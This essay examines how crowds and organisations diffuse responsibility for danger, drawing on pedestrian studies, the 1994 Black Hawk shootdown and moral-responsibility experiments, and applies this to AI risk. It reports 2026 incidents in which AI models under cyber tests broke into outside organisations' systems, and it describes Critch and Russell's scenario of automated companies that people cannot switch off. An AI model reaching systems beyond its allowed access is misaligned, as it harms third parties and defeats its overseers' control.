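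Pedestrian behaviour in two Israeli cities gives a reason to doubt that people treat a waiting crowd as a warning about the traffic. In ultra-Orthodox Bnei Brak, 44% of secular pedestrians crossed on red, compared with 21% of ultra-Orthodox ones. In secular Petah Tikva, 23% of ultra-Orthodox pedestrians did so, compared with 13% of secular ones. Away from home, each group crossed on red about twice as often as the locals. The traffic is equally dangerous in either city, but people may care less about a stranger's disapproval than a neighbour's. Rosenbloom and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

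The comparison of France and Japan supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears to. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* analysed 5,445 crossings at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. Pedestrians crossed on red in 41.9% of the Strasbourg crossings and 2.1% of those in Nagoya. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found rates of 67% in France and 6.9% in Japan for people with no one nearby, and the researchers conclude that the presence of others strongly restrains pedestrians, especially in Japan. They think people fear criticism more than a fine.

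However, the figures for people alone and in company come from separate studies, and the lower figures include people who arrived on green and had no reason to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% crossed on red in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya. The French figure is higher than the one for people alone, so Rosenbloom's observations, which compared larger and smaller crowds at the same crossing, are better evidence that company restrains people.

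In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Investigate Why Cyclists Run Red Lights*, about 55% of 451 filmed cyclists rode through a red light. Cyclists were more likely to do so when fewer people were waiting at the line and when more riders were already going through.

*Decision-Making Processes Underlying Pedestrian Behaviors at Signalized Crossings* (2019), a follow-up to the research in Strasbourg and Nagoya, offers a simple account of how the two effects combine. In its simulations each waiting pedestrian has some inclination of their own to set off, λ, and a tendency to imitate, C. If k people have already stepped out, the chance that a given pedestrian will follow in the next moment is

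λ + C × k

This describes someone who pays attention only to those who are moving, as the French pedestrians seemed to. The Japanese pedestrians also took account of the number still waiting, n. For them the formula becomes

λ + C × k/n

Suppose ten people of the second kind are at the kerb and one steps out. Nine are still waiting, so the pull on each of them is only C/9. If five have gone and five remain, the pull is C, nine times as strong. Their readiness to imitate therefore holds the crowd back at first and later draws it across, so the first person to go faces the most resistance and each person after that faces less.

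Pedestrians do not behave quite like the laboratories in the cascade model. Japanese pedestrians followed each other off the kerb most readily when the light was green and copying was fairly safe. On red, pedestrians in general hesitated longer before following someone, perhaps because they were checking the road for themselves. Such checking should make a crossing safer than the model implies, but it offers less reassurance about technologies whose dangers nobody can check at a glance.

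### Whether anything could be a fire alarm for AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He wrote that he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, yet people who sit and look at smoke will leave when an alarm rings.

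Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, rather than by providing evidence of a fire. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Three people may all have noticed smoke, but each can still wonder whether the others have, and what they would think of someone who ran. Once the alarm rings, each knows that the others have heard it and that nobody will laugh at them for leaving. People who hesitate when they see smoke believe they are unsure about the fire. Yudkowsky thinks they are really unsure about each other, because if the fire were what they doubted, they would hesitate even more over an alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke.

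He then argues that nothing will do this for AI. People who say it is too early to work on the dangers are implicitly relying on some future event to make it clear to everyone that the time has come. But inventors have often failed to see what was about to happen. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would begin to prepare at once, and anyone who proposed waiting would have to explain what should be done later and when. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who do not act on uncertain signs will usually do nothing until it is essentially over.

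Grace (2021) replied that fire alarms do not work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, and several assumed that somebody would come and lead them out if it mattered. She also quotes a person who had to interrupt a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal because it was continuing through an alarm. Even after the interruption, the people in the room hesitated.

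Besides these anecdotes and demonstrations, Grace makes a logical point. If people sometimes ignore alarms, and everyone knows it, then someone who hears one cannot be sure that everyone else thinks it is acceptable to leave. Common knowledge requires that certainty, so an alarm that often fails to create common knowledge will have trouble ever creating it.

She thinks that an alarm is more likely to help by giving a cautious person something to point to. When she gets up to look for a fire because she can smell smoke, people tend to think her foolish. If an alarm were ringing she would seem reasonable, because the judgement would not be hers alone. A friend who was willing to say that this was smoke and they had to leave could do the same for her, even if he was not very reliable. (One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a plainer explanation, which is that schools drill children to leave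 when the alarm rings. If so, an alarm about AI would work only if people had agreed beforehand what to do when they heard it.)

Grace accepts that people show less fear when others are watching, and that this makes society slower to respond to danger than it should be, but she thinks the paralysis is only partial. In her account, evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it less embarrassing for others to follow. She points out that no single event made it acceptable to believe that the world is round. She says this process looks unhealthy and does not claim it will be fast enough for AI, but she thinks people can correct for the bias and reduce it.

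Yudkowsky and Grace both believe that embarrassment suppresses concern, and both want people to act before they feel sure that others are with them. But on Yudkowsky's account, concern should stay muted until it is too late, whatever happens in the meantime, while on Grace's it should rise in steps as people risk their reputations and events bear them out.

Later events fit her account better. People signed the May 2023 statement on extinction without a disaster first making it safe to do so. The list of names also did some of what Yudkowsky wanted from an alarm, since both the signatories and those who had kept quiet could see who had signed.

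The summer of 2026 was a harder test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because it brought the kind of event that might have served as an alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, and both companies paused some of their work. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed. But Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump rejected guardrails on AI. Everyone concerned could have known about the incidents, but they still disagreed about what the incidents meant, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

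Amodei and Altman were not new to the subject either, since both had signed the 2023 statement. The incidents seem to have changed what they would ask for in public more than whether they were worried. AI systems were also becoming much more capable at the time, which might have prompted the same statements without any break-ins. And what a few executives say is weak evidence of whether engineers and officials now find it easier to admit they are worried. Even if concern is growing in the way Grace describes, it may be growing too slowly, and one summer's events are not enough to tell whether it is.

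## How divided work leaves the whole risk without an owner

Someone may see a danger clearly, without being reassured by other people's calm, and still leave it alone because they think it isn't their job to deal with it. In an organisation, they are often right. Each person is responsible for one part of the work, and everyone can do their part well while no one is responsible for the overall risk.

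Suppose ten teams each build one component of a chemical plant, and each must keep the chance that its component causes a serious accident to 1%. If all ten succeed and the components fail independently, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Every team could truthfully tell a manager that it had met its target, and none would have broken a rule, because the rules didn't limit the risk for the whole plant.

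The risks of real systems are harder to add up, because a part that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already been proven in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, nobody told the pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

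Ulrich Beck built a theory of modern society around this sort of failure, which he called "organised irresponsibility" in 1988. C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951 to describe organisations so impersonal that nobody could tell who held power in them. *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) explains that Beck thought specialisation was much of the cause. When thousands of people contribute to a hazard and depend on one another, each can blame the others. The law adds to the problem because a court usually has to trace a harm to a particular person or firm, and if it can't, nobody is held liable.

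Beck's claim is probably too strong if it means that individual fault can never be found. Galantino studied the public discussion of a fatal accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in 2007. The trial did reveal serious individual failings, but she argues that once people had someone to blame, they stopped asking about everyone else who had contributed and could go on believing that the technology was fully under control.

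In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the moral side of this subject the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person had helped to cause the outcome, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

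These questions show more people to be at fault than one might expect. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that an oil company executive cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not foresee a particular crew skipping a particular step. It is enough that he should have known such mistakes were likely when the company rewarded speed. But Thompson thinks individual blame does not fully account for a large oil spill or a banking crisis, because the damage is out of proportion to all the individual faults combined. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. This disagreement may not matter much for preventing the next disaster, because if nobody had the job of assessing the total risk, someone should have it next time either way.

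### Procedures with two people responsible, or none

Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov give a precise version of this in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. People act once each, in a fixed order, and know what those before them have done. If things turn out badly, a person is responsible if she had some action available that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever the people after her did. When two or more people are responsible in this sense, the procedure has diffusion. When nobody is, it has a gap. (Diffusion here is a fact about who could have prevented the harm. In the bystander experiments it was a feeling, though the fact may well encourage the feeling.)

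Their example is a dance competition. A team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must present a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify them. Who is responsible depends on the order in which they dressed.

| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a matching pair | Result |
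|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | Neither |

If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, whatever they are wearing. Neither man could have guaranteed a match before she chose, so she alone is responsible. A procedure can therefore avoid both faults without putting one person in charge of everything, as long as exactly one person can still correct the outcome however badly the others have chosen.

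Changing the order does not always help. Responsibility is diffused between the two factories on the river whichever acts first, because the fish die only if both pollute, so either could have saved them by refusing. The opposite problem arises with clemency for death row prisoners, which in many American states needs the support of both a board and the governor. Suppose the board refuses first and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his life, since the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor could not overrule the board. By this definition neither is responsible for his death, and the same gap remains if the governor decides first.

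Raising the alarm is like the river case, since everyone who kept quiet is responsible and can point to the others. Holding back is more like the clemency petition, because the first developer to go ahead can truthfully say that stopping would not have guaranteed anything.

This last result should make us suspicious of the definition. The board's refusal was enough by itself to ensure the execution, and most people would hold the board responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which anyone whose action guarantees the harm is responsible for it. Under that definition the board is responsible, so there is no gap. Whether an arrangement leaves nobody responsible therefore depends partly on whether we ask who could have prevented the harm or who ensured it.

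Large procedures are also provably hard to check. Showing that a procedure has no gap means showing that for every way things can go wrong, there is someone with an action that works for every later response. Logicians call a problem with this "for every, there is, for every" pattern Π₃, and this one is as hard as any in that class. Ruling out diffusion is a simpler problem, in the class Π₂. Surprisingly, ruling out gaps and diffusion together is also in Π₂, which makes it simpler than ruling out gaps alone. No one should expect a quick general test that an organisation could run on its own rules, although people can still reason through a small procedure by hand.

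### Why another checker can reduce safety

Adding someone to watch a risk that nobody is watching is the obvious response, but it may backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure.

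One of his reasons is shirking. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 90% of faults. Her employer hires a second inspector, and because each now relies a little on the other, each catches only 65%. If they miss faults independently, the share that gets past both is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, compared with 10% when she worked alone, and the employer pays twice as much. Each inspector would have to catch about 68% of faults just to match her earlier result.

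A fall from 90% to 65% is close to what the seizure experiment found, where the response rate fell from 85% to 62% when a student believed that one other person was listening. If two such listeners acted independently, both would fail to respond about 14% of the time, compared with 15% for one listener alone, so adding the second would barely lower the chance that no one responds.

Sagan's second reason is that one fault can defeat every safeguard at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Among guards, the equivalent is a recruit who works for the attackers, and each new recruit raises the chance of hiring one. Inspectors can share a weakness too. Two inspectors who each catch 90% of faults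 independently will together miss only 1%. But if they use the same list of tests, and 5% of faults are of a kind that the list can't detect, they will miss at least 5%, and adding more inspectors who use that list won't help.

Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that they missed the error because of shirking. That is only his guess, and they would also have missed it if they had all been looking at the wrong documents.

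How much weight to give shirking depends on how fast people slacken. Sagan illustrated it with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and supposed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried some milder assumptions. If e is the effectiveness of each guard and n is the number of guards, the effectiveness of the whole force is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

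| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% of what is left | Each extra guard takes off 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a force of six guards is useless, which is hard to believe. Bunn observes that many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not find that each guard becomes useless once there are more than a few. Under the milder assumptions, extra guards help for a while and then make little difference.

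He also gives reasons why guards might do better in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a bigger force might stand and fight. But he also found some evidence that plants which added guards in a hurry had overworked the old ones and checked the backgrounds of the new ones less carefully. No public data showed whether adding guards helped or hurt security overall. Bunn suggested collecting such data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

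*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) uses a computer simulation to separate Sagan's three effects. In the simulation, shirking wasted much of the benefit of new guards, but security fell because an infiltrator became more likely. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence about real guards. Still, it suggests that an organisation worried about idle checkers should worry at least as much about checkers who share the same blind spot.

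### The helicopters over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The coalition that had fought Iraq in 1991 was enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. The passengers included American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser, according to GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress. An AWACS aircraft, which carries radar and a crew of controllers, was flying over Turkey to direct air traffic and warn of threats.

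Several arrangements should have prevented this. The coalition's daily flight orders listed the aircraft in the zone but omitted details of the helicopter flight. According to the Wikipedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the staff responsible did not consider the helicopter unit part of the operation, and neither the colonel who directed them nor his predecessors had set up any procedure for passing on its plans. The commander the helicopters served had telephoned that colonel the night before to tell him about the flight, but apparently nobody told the fighter unit or the AWACS crew.

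The crews were also supposed to meet the day before to compare routes, times and radio frequencies. Even after the disaster, the chief of staff of the US European Command relied on this arrangement to have worked. When reporters asked about the meeting, he said it was safe to assume, as a matter of routine, that it had taken place, the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported the next day.

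Aboard the AWACS aircraft, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters crossed into Iraq but stayed on the first controller's frequency, while the fighter pilots were talking to the second. The helicopters appeared on the controllers' screens at times. The fighter pilots twice reported radar contacts to the controllers, but nobody aboard the AWACS said that the contacts might be friendly. The National Interest's *Tragedy* links this silence to the flight orders, which held no details of the helicopters, so the controller had none to pass on and the pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the airspace they had come to clear.

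The last safeguard was visual identification by the pilots. The lead pilot flew past and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. His wingman was supposed to identify them independently, but he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), a comment on Sagan's paper, describes how each pilot assumed that the other had made a correct identification. The lead pilot took the wingman's report as confirmation, while the wingman thought he was supporting a judgement the lead had already made. A pilot who knew that nobody else would check might have flown past again.

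Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. A court martial tried one officer from the AWACS crew and acquitted him. The best-known analysis is *Friendly Fire* (2000) by Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate. He tried to explain how so many people could behave more or less normally and produce such an abnormal result. In his account, the pilots saw what they expected to see, and the AWACS crew shared the responsibility for watching so widely that no one felt obliged to speak. The organisation had also divided the work between the Army and the Air Force without properly joining it up again, and one heading in the book is "Whatever You Divide, You Have to Put Back Together Again".

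He also explains why nobody noticed sooner, using an idea he calls practical drift. Units adapt written rules to their daily work, usually for good reasons. For convenience, the helicopter crews stayed on one frequency and the staff left them out of the flight orders. Each habit was harmless as long as everyone else followed the rules, and each unit assumed that the others did. The habits diverged for about three years, until one morning several of them together contributed to the accident.

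Nobody can know which safeguard would have been enough that morning, and almost any accident looks like a chain of missed chances in hindsight. Some people also made plain errors. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and a better look would have saved 26 lives regardless of what the staff had left out of the orders. But he was working under rules that assumed other people had told him what was in the sky, and punishing him would not have added the helicopters to the next day's orders.

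### AI engineers and their supply chain

An AI product also passes through many hands. One group collects data, another trains a general model, a third adapts it, and a fourth builds it into a service, which a customer may then use for another purpose. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). They asked about guidelines for responsible AI, which include questions about how a system might cause harm. Many engineers did not think these questions were theirs to answer. They felt that they lacked the power or knowledge, or that the work belonged to someone before or after them in the chain.

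Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that an engineer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity is useful because it lets people work separately, but it also leads them to treat anything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. An engineer who writes a general tool for recognising faces cannot know who will use it, and the customer cannot see how it was trained, so each lacks some of the information needed to judge the risk.

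Some of these engineers were surely right about the limits of their power, and we cannot tell from 27 interviews how common the attitude is. Widder and Nafus make a modest proposal. They would ask what each engineer owes to the people directly before and after her in the chain, and what those people need to hear from her, rather than ask her to foresee every consequence of a finished product. In the helicopter case, the equivalent would have been a telephone call from the staff to the fighter unit.

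When no single part of a system accounts for a harm, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to it. Kroll and colleagues use the example of a hospital chatbot that recommends an unsuitable drug, where a nurse has the job of approving its advice. If the patient suffers, people blame the nurse for not catching the mistake. Similarly, after one of Uber's self-driving cars failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. People's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works, so a human backup is less reliable than the system's design suggests. The engineers who count on that backup may also become less careful.

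*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the same pattern across a whole industry. It classifies the ways AI could harm an entire society by asking a series of questions about the people who made the technology. The first is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for it. If not, the harm belongs to the first class, "diffusion of responsibility". If so, it falls into one of five other classes, depending on whether the group expected a large effect, expected harm, or intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

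Critch and Russell's real example is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People were able to reverse most of the damage. Prosecutors later charged one trader in London with contributing to the crash, but no single trader could have caused it without the other firms' programs. Critch and Russell also imagine a future in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI because doing so makes them faster and cheaper. Eventually a group of fully automated companies, trading mainly with each other, uses up resources that people need to live. No one decides that this should happen, and by the time people agree that it is harmful, they depend on the companies too much to switch them off.

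The story is an illustration, and it assumes that regulators fail at each stage. The classification is useful because it includes disasters that no developer causes alone, which a search for one badly behaved AI system would miss. But it treats a company as one unified group, so a danger that neither of two teams in a company handles goes in a different class, usually the one for outcomes worse than the company expected. The helicopter case would go there too, because one military operation was accountable for both pairs of aircraft.

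The same question arose in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had entered outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's disclosure, on July 30, concerned three organisations and three models, one of them internal, in evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests measured how well the models could attack computers, so safety depended on isolating the models from real systems.

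A developer may run such a test itself or use a specialist contractor such as Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for leading developers. The developer can then assume that the contractor, as the specialist, has closed off the test, while the contractor can assume that the developer has checked what its model can reach. A misconfiguration does not prove that this happened, since one side may have had the job and made a mistake. The fix depends on which it was, because a careless checker needs better methods or a second look, whereas a job that nobody holds has to be assigned to a named person before the next test starts.

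Anthropic first responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August. A pause prevents further breaches while it lasts. Whether testing is safer when it resumes depends on who must confirm that a test is closed, and whether that person can stop it from starting.

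The Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test. Kroll and colleagues recount that the plant delayed the test for many hours so that nearby factories could have the power to meet their production quotas. The test then fell to a late shift, who did not recognise how hazardous the reactor's condition had become.

### Divided work that keeps people safe

Work still has to be divided, because nobody could design, build and inspect an airliner alone, and a specialist will find faults in an engine that a generalist would miss. Some organisations that divide dangerous work as finely as anyone have long records of doing it safely. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, for example, assures the quality of submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues report that since the programme began, the Navy has lost only one vessel covered by it, the USS *Scorpion*, whose overhaul the Navy had cut short to return it to service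 sooner.

According to research, such organisations give many people the duty to notice problems but are clear about who makes each decision. A junior crew member may report a loose fitting, and everyone knows which officer has to act on the report. This avoids the problem aboard the AWACS aircraft, where many people were watching but no one was clearly responsible for speaking up.

They also let responsibilities overlap, which seems to conflict with Jiang and Naumov's ideal of exactly one responsible person. If Ann alone can save the team and she forgets, the team is out. For a serious danger, it would be better to have two people who could each prevent the harm, as long as neither relaxes because of the other. For example, two people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. (Russian guard forces use three, according to Bunn.) An organisation can protect this overlap by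 giving inspectors different lists, keeping each one's results from the other until both have finished, and making each sign for her own inspection. If each inspector still caught 90% of faults under those conditions, together they would miss one in a hundred.

Permission to object does little good unless an objection can change the decision. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. For the same reason, a company gains little by appointing an official critic. In experiments with teams, a person assigned to play devil's advocate has limited effect because the others know she is playing a role. Kroll and colleagues think the important thing is for the organisation to agree in advance that certain kinds of concern will stop the work.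 Otherwise, the person who raises a concern has to win the argument each time, usually with a deadline approaching.

That still leaves the combined risk, which nobody owned in the chemical plant with ten careful teams. Thompson would give it an owner by appointing specific people to oversee an organisation's structure, look for faults in how its parts fit together, and make or recommend changes. If a fault they should have found then caused a disaster, everyone would know whom to hold responsible, however many people had contributed. He admits the irony of answering the problem of many hands by adding more hands. But unlike Sagan's extra guards, these people would have a task that nobody else is doing.

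Such overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but Thompson sees that these requirements conflict. The best information comes from friends inside, and people find it hard to be severe with friends. In the example of the laboratory whose model might help someone make a pathogen, the staff knew a great deal but were not independent, and the independent outside evaluator could not learn much in ten days with the laboratory's own list of tests.

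People also disagree about whether to blame individuals. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to single anyone out, and Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for future officials. But safe organisations often promise not to punish honest mistakes, since a mechanic who expects punishment will hide the loose bolt. Both positions seem right, but about different people. The mechanic should be able to report the bolt without fear, while whoever runs the inspection system should have to explain why it depended on the mechanic's honesty.

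Overseers of this kind also need an organisation with the authority to appoint them. An engineer who sees a danger that has developed between rival companies may find that no one is in charge of it and no one can put her in charge. She can still decide whether to keep doing her own part.

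## The argument that one person's refusal makes no difference

An engineer who thinks of resigning over a danger will soon run into the objection that it would change nothing. Her employer would hire someone else, the work would continue, and she would be out of a job. This is the replacement argument, and it runs as follows:

1. If I refuse, someone equally able will do the work.
2. The outcome will then be the same as if I had done it.
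3. So my refusal achieves nothing.
4. So I may as well take part.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to an OpenAI researcher who thinks that AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone. If she turns the job down, OpenAI will probably build it anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would. If she accepts, she gets a six- or seven-figure salary and, if everyone survives, perhaps some of the fame. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started an AI company, gave a similar reason in June 2025. He said he had dragged his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

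Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the replacement argument partly explains why people go ahead, but doubt that it explains most of it. They give more weight to ordinary failings, such as getting used to high risks, becoming attached to hopeful ideas, and saying that AI may kill everyone without really imagining it. They add that some AI researchers now answer worried parents by saying that China would otherwise get there first, which is not what people said when OpenAI began. Someone whose only reason for going ahead was that others would should also be keen to discuss a treaty that stopped everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued with the people they describe for years, so their impressions are not neutral evidence. Whether the replacement argument is correct is a separate question from how it affects people, because a person can use a sound argument as an excuse or be sincerely moved by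 a bad one.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when somebody else's choice could make their own good behaviour pointless. Of the 252 people they recruited in Bonn, mostly students, 124 decided alone. Each could save a healthy young mouse and earn nothing, or take €10, in which case the researchers would gas the mouse. They had already seen a video showing what the gassing looked like.

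The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each chose between nothing and €10 without knowing what the others were choosing, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice would die. Saving them was therefore a case of holding back. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some and cost none. Participants learned this afterwards.)

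When deciding alone, 46.0% of people took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. A second experiment replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, or €120 for a group of eight. In some groups everyone decided at once, while in others people took turns and each knew whether someone had already destroyed the donation. Participants then unexpectedly got a second round.

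| Share who took the money | Alone | In a group, all at once | In a group, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

No group of eight saved its mice, mostly because the rule required all eight members to refuse the money. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, 54% of the time, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or 0.7%. The evidence that being in a group makes people more likely to take the money is the rise in the share who took it, from 46.0% alone to 58.6% in groups. That rise is moderate and would arise by chance about one time in 25, but the charity experiment makes the evidence more convincing.

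Falk and colleagues explain the rise by the chance of being pivotal, meaning that one's own choice alone decides the outcome. Let c be how much the deaths of the mice would trouble a participant, measured in units of €10, and let q be the chance that all seven others refuse the money. If she takes it, the mice certainly die, and her result is 1 − c. If she refuses, they die unless all the others refuse too, so her result is −(1 − q)c. She does better by taking the money whenever

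qc < 1

If she is sure her choice is pivotal, she refuses the €10 as long as the mice matter more to her than the money. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is, she refuses only if they matter more to her than €100. Each person who takes the money lowers the other seven's chance of being pivotal, which may persuade some of them to take it too.

Half the participants in the mouse groups put their chance of being pivotal at 10% or less, and those who put it lower were much more likely to take the money. Participants still overestimated the chance, which was about 0.2% given how people actually chose. Among those who were certain that their choice could not matter, 18% refused the money anyway.

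The link between beliefs and choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to assume that others resemble them. Someone who wanted the money may have expected the rest to want it too, without that expectation having influenced her choice. Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved observers to guess what the charity groups would do, and their guesses were similar to the participants'. That counts against the idea that participants talked themselves into a convenient belief, but it doesn't rule out that selfish people expect others to be selfish too.

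### Whether a social norm weakens the excuse

A strong shared sense that an act is wrong might restrain people who would otherwise take the money because they believe they are replaceable. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which a selfish opportunity that one person passed up could go to someone else. An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that participants did not use the excuse that someone else would do it when a social norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place.

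By 2023, Bartling and Özdemir had weakened their claim, writing that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse that refusing makes no difference. Their caution is sensible, since finding no effect of the excuse where a norm exists does not prove that the norm removed the effect.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found a norm that did not stop people from trading at a charity's expense. Participants traded in a laboratory market where each trade earned them money and cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In some markets each person could trade only one unit, or only three, so anyone who abstained reduced the total number of trades. In another, any trader could supply everybody, so abstaining saved no donations. With a limit of one unit, 16% of participants attempted trades that brought them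 tiny gains at a comparatively large cost to the charity. The share was 32% with a limit of three and 83% with no effective limit.

Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all these markets. Where abstaining was futile, they still recognised the norm, but most of them stopped following it. People with middling scruples behaved just as badly in a market of their own, so a few ruthless traders were not responsible. Ziegler and colleagues also gave some traders selected information about earlier sessions to make them believe that more of the others were trading. Those traders then traded more themselves. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment offers that people behave this way because they believe they are replaceable.

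The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may also weaken the norm against doing it. In a survey experiment on consumption and carbon emissions, part of a doctoral dissertation, Holzmann (2026) found that offering people this excuse led to more selfish choices and made such choices seem more common and more acceptable.

A norm therefore probably helps, but we should not expect it to do much where refusal is plainly futile. But these experiments may understate how strongly a norm affects people at work. Participants in the mouse experiment collected their pay in sealed envelopes so nobody would know what they had done, whereas an engineer's colleagues know where she works, and she has to live with their opinion of her for years.

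### Beans and torturers

People also say "it makes no difference" when their own part in a harm is too small to notice. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The bandits later begin to have scruples, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one. The villagers go as hungry as before, but each bandit can now say that he has done no one any noticeable harm.

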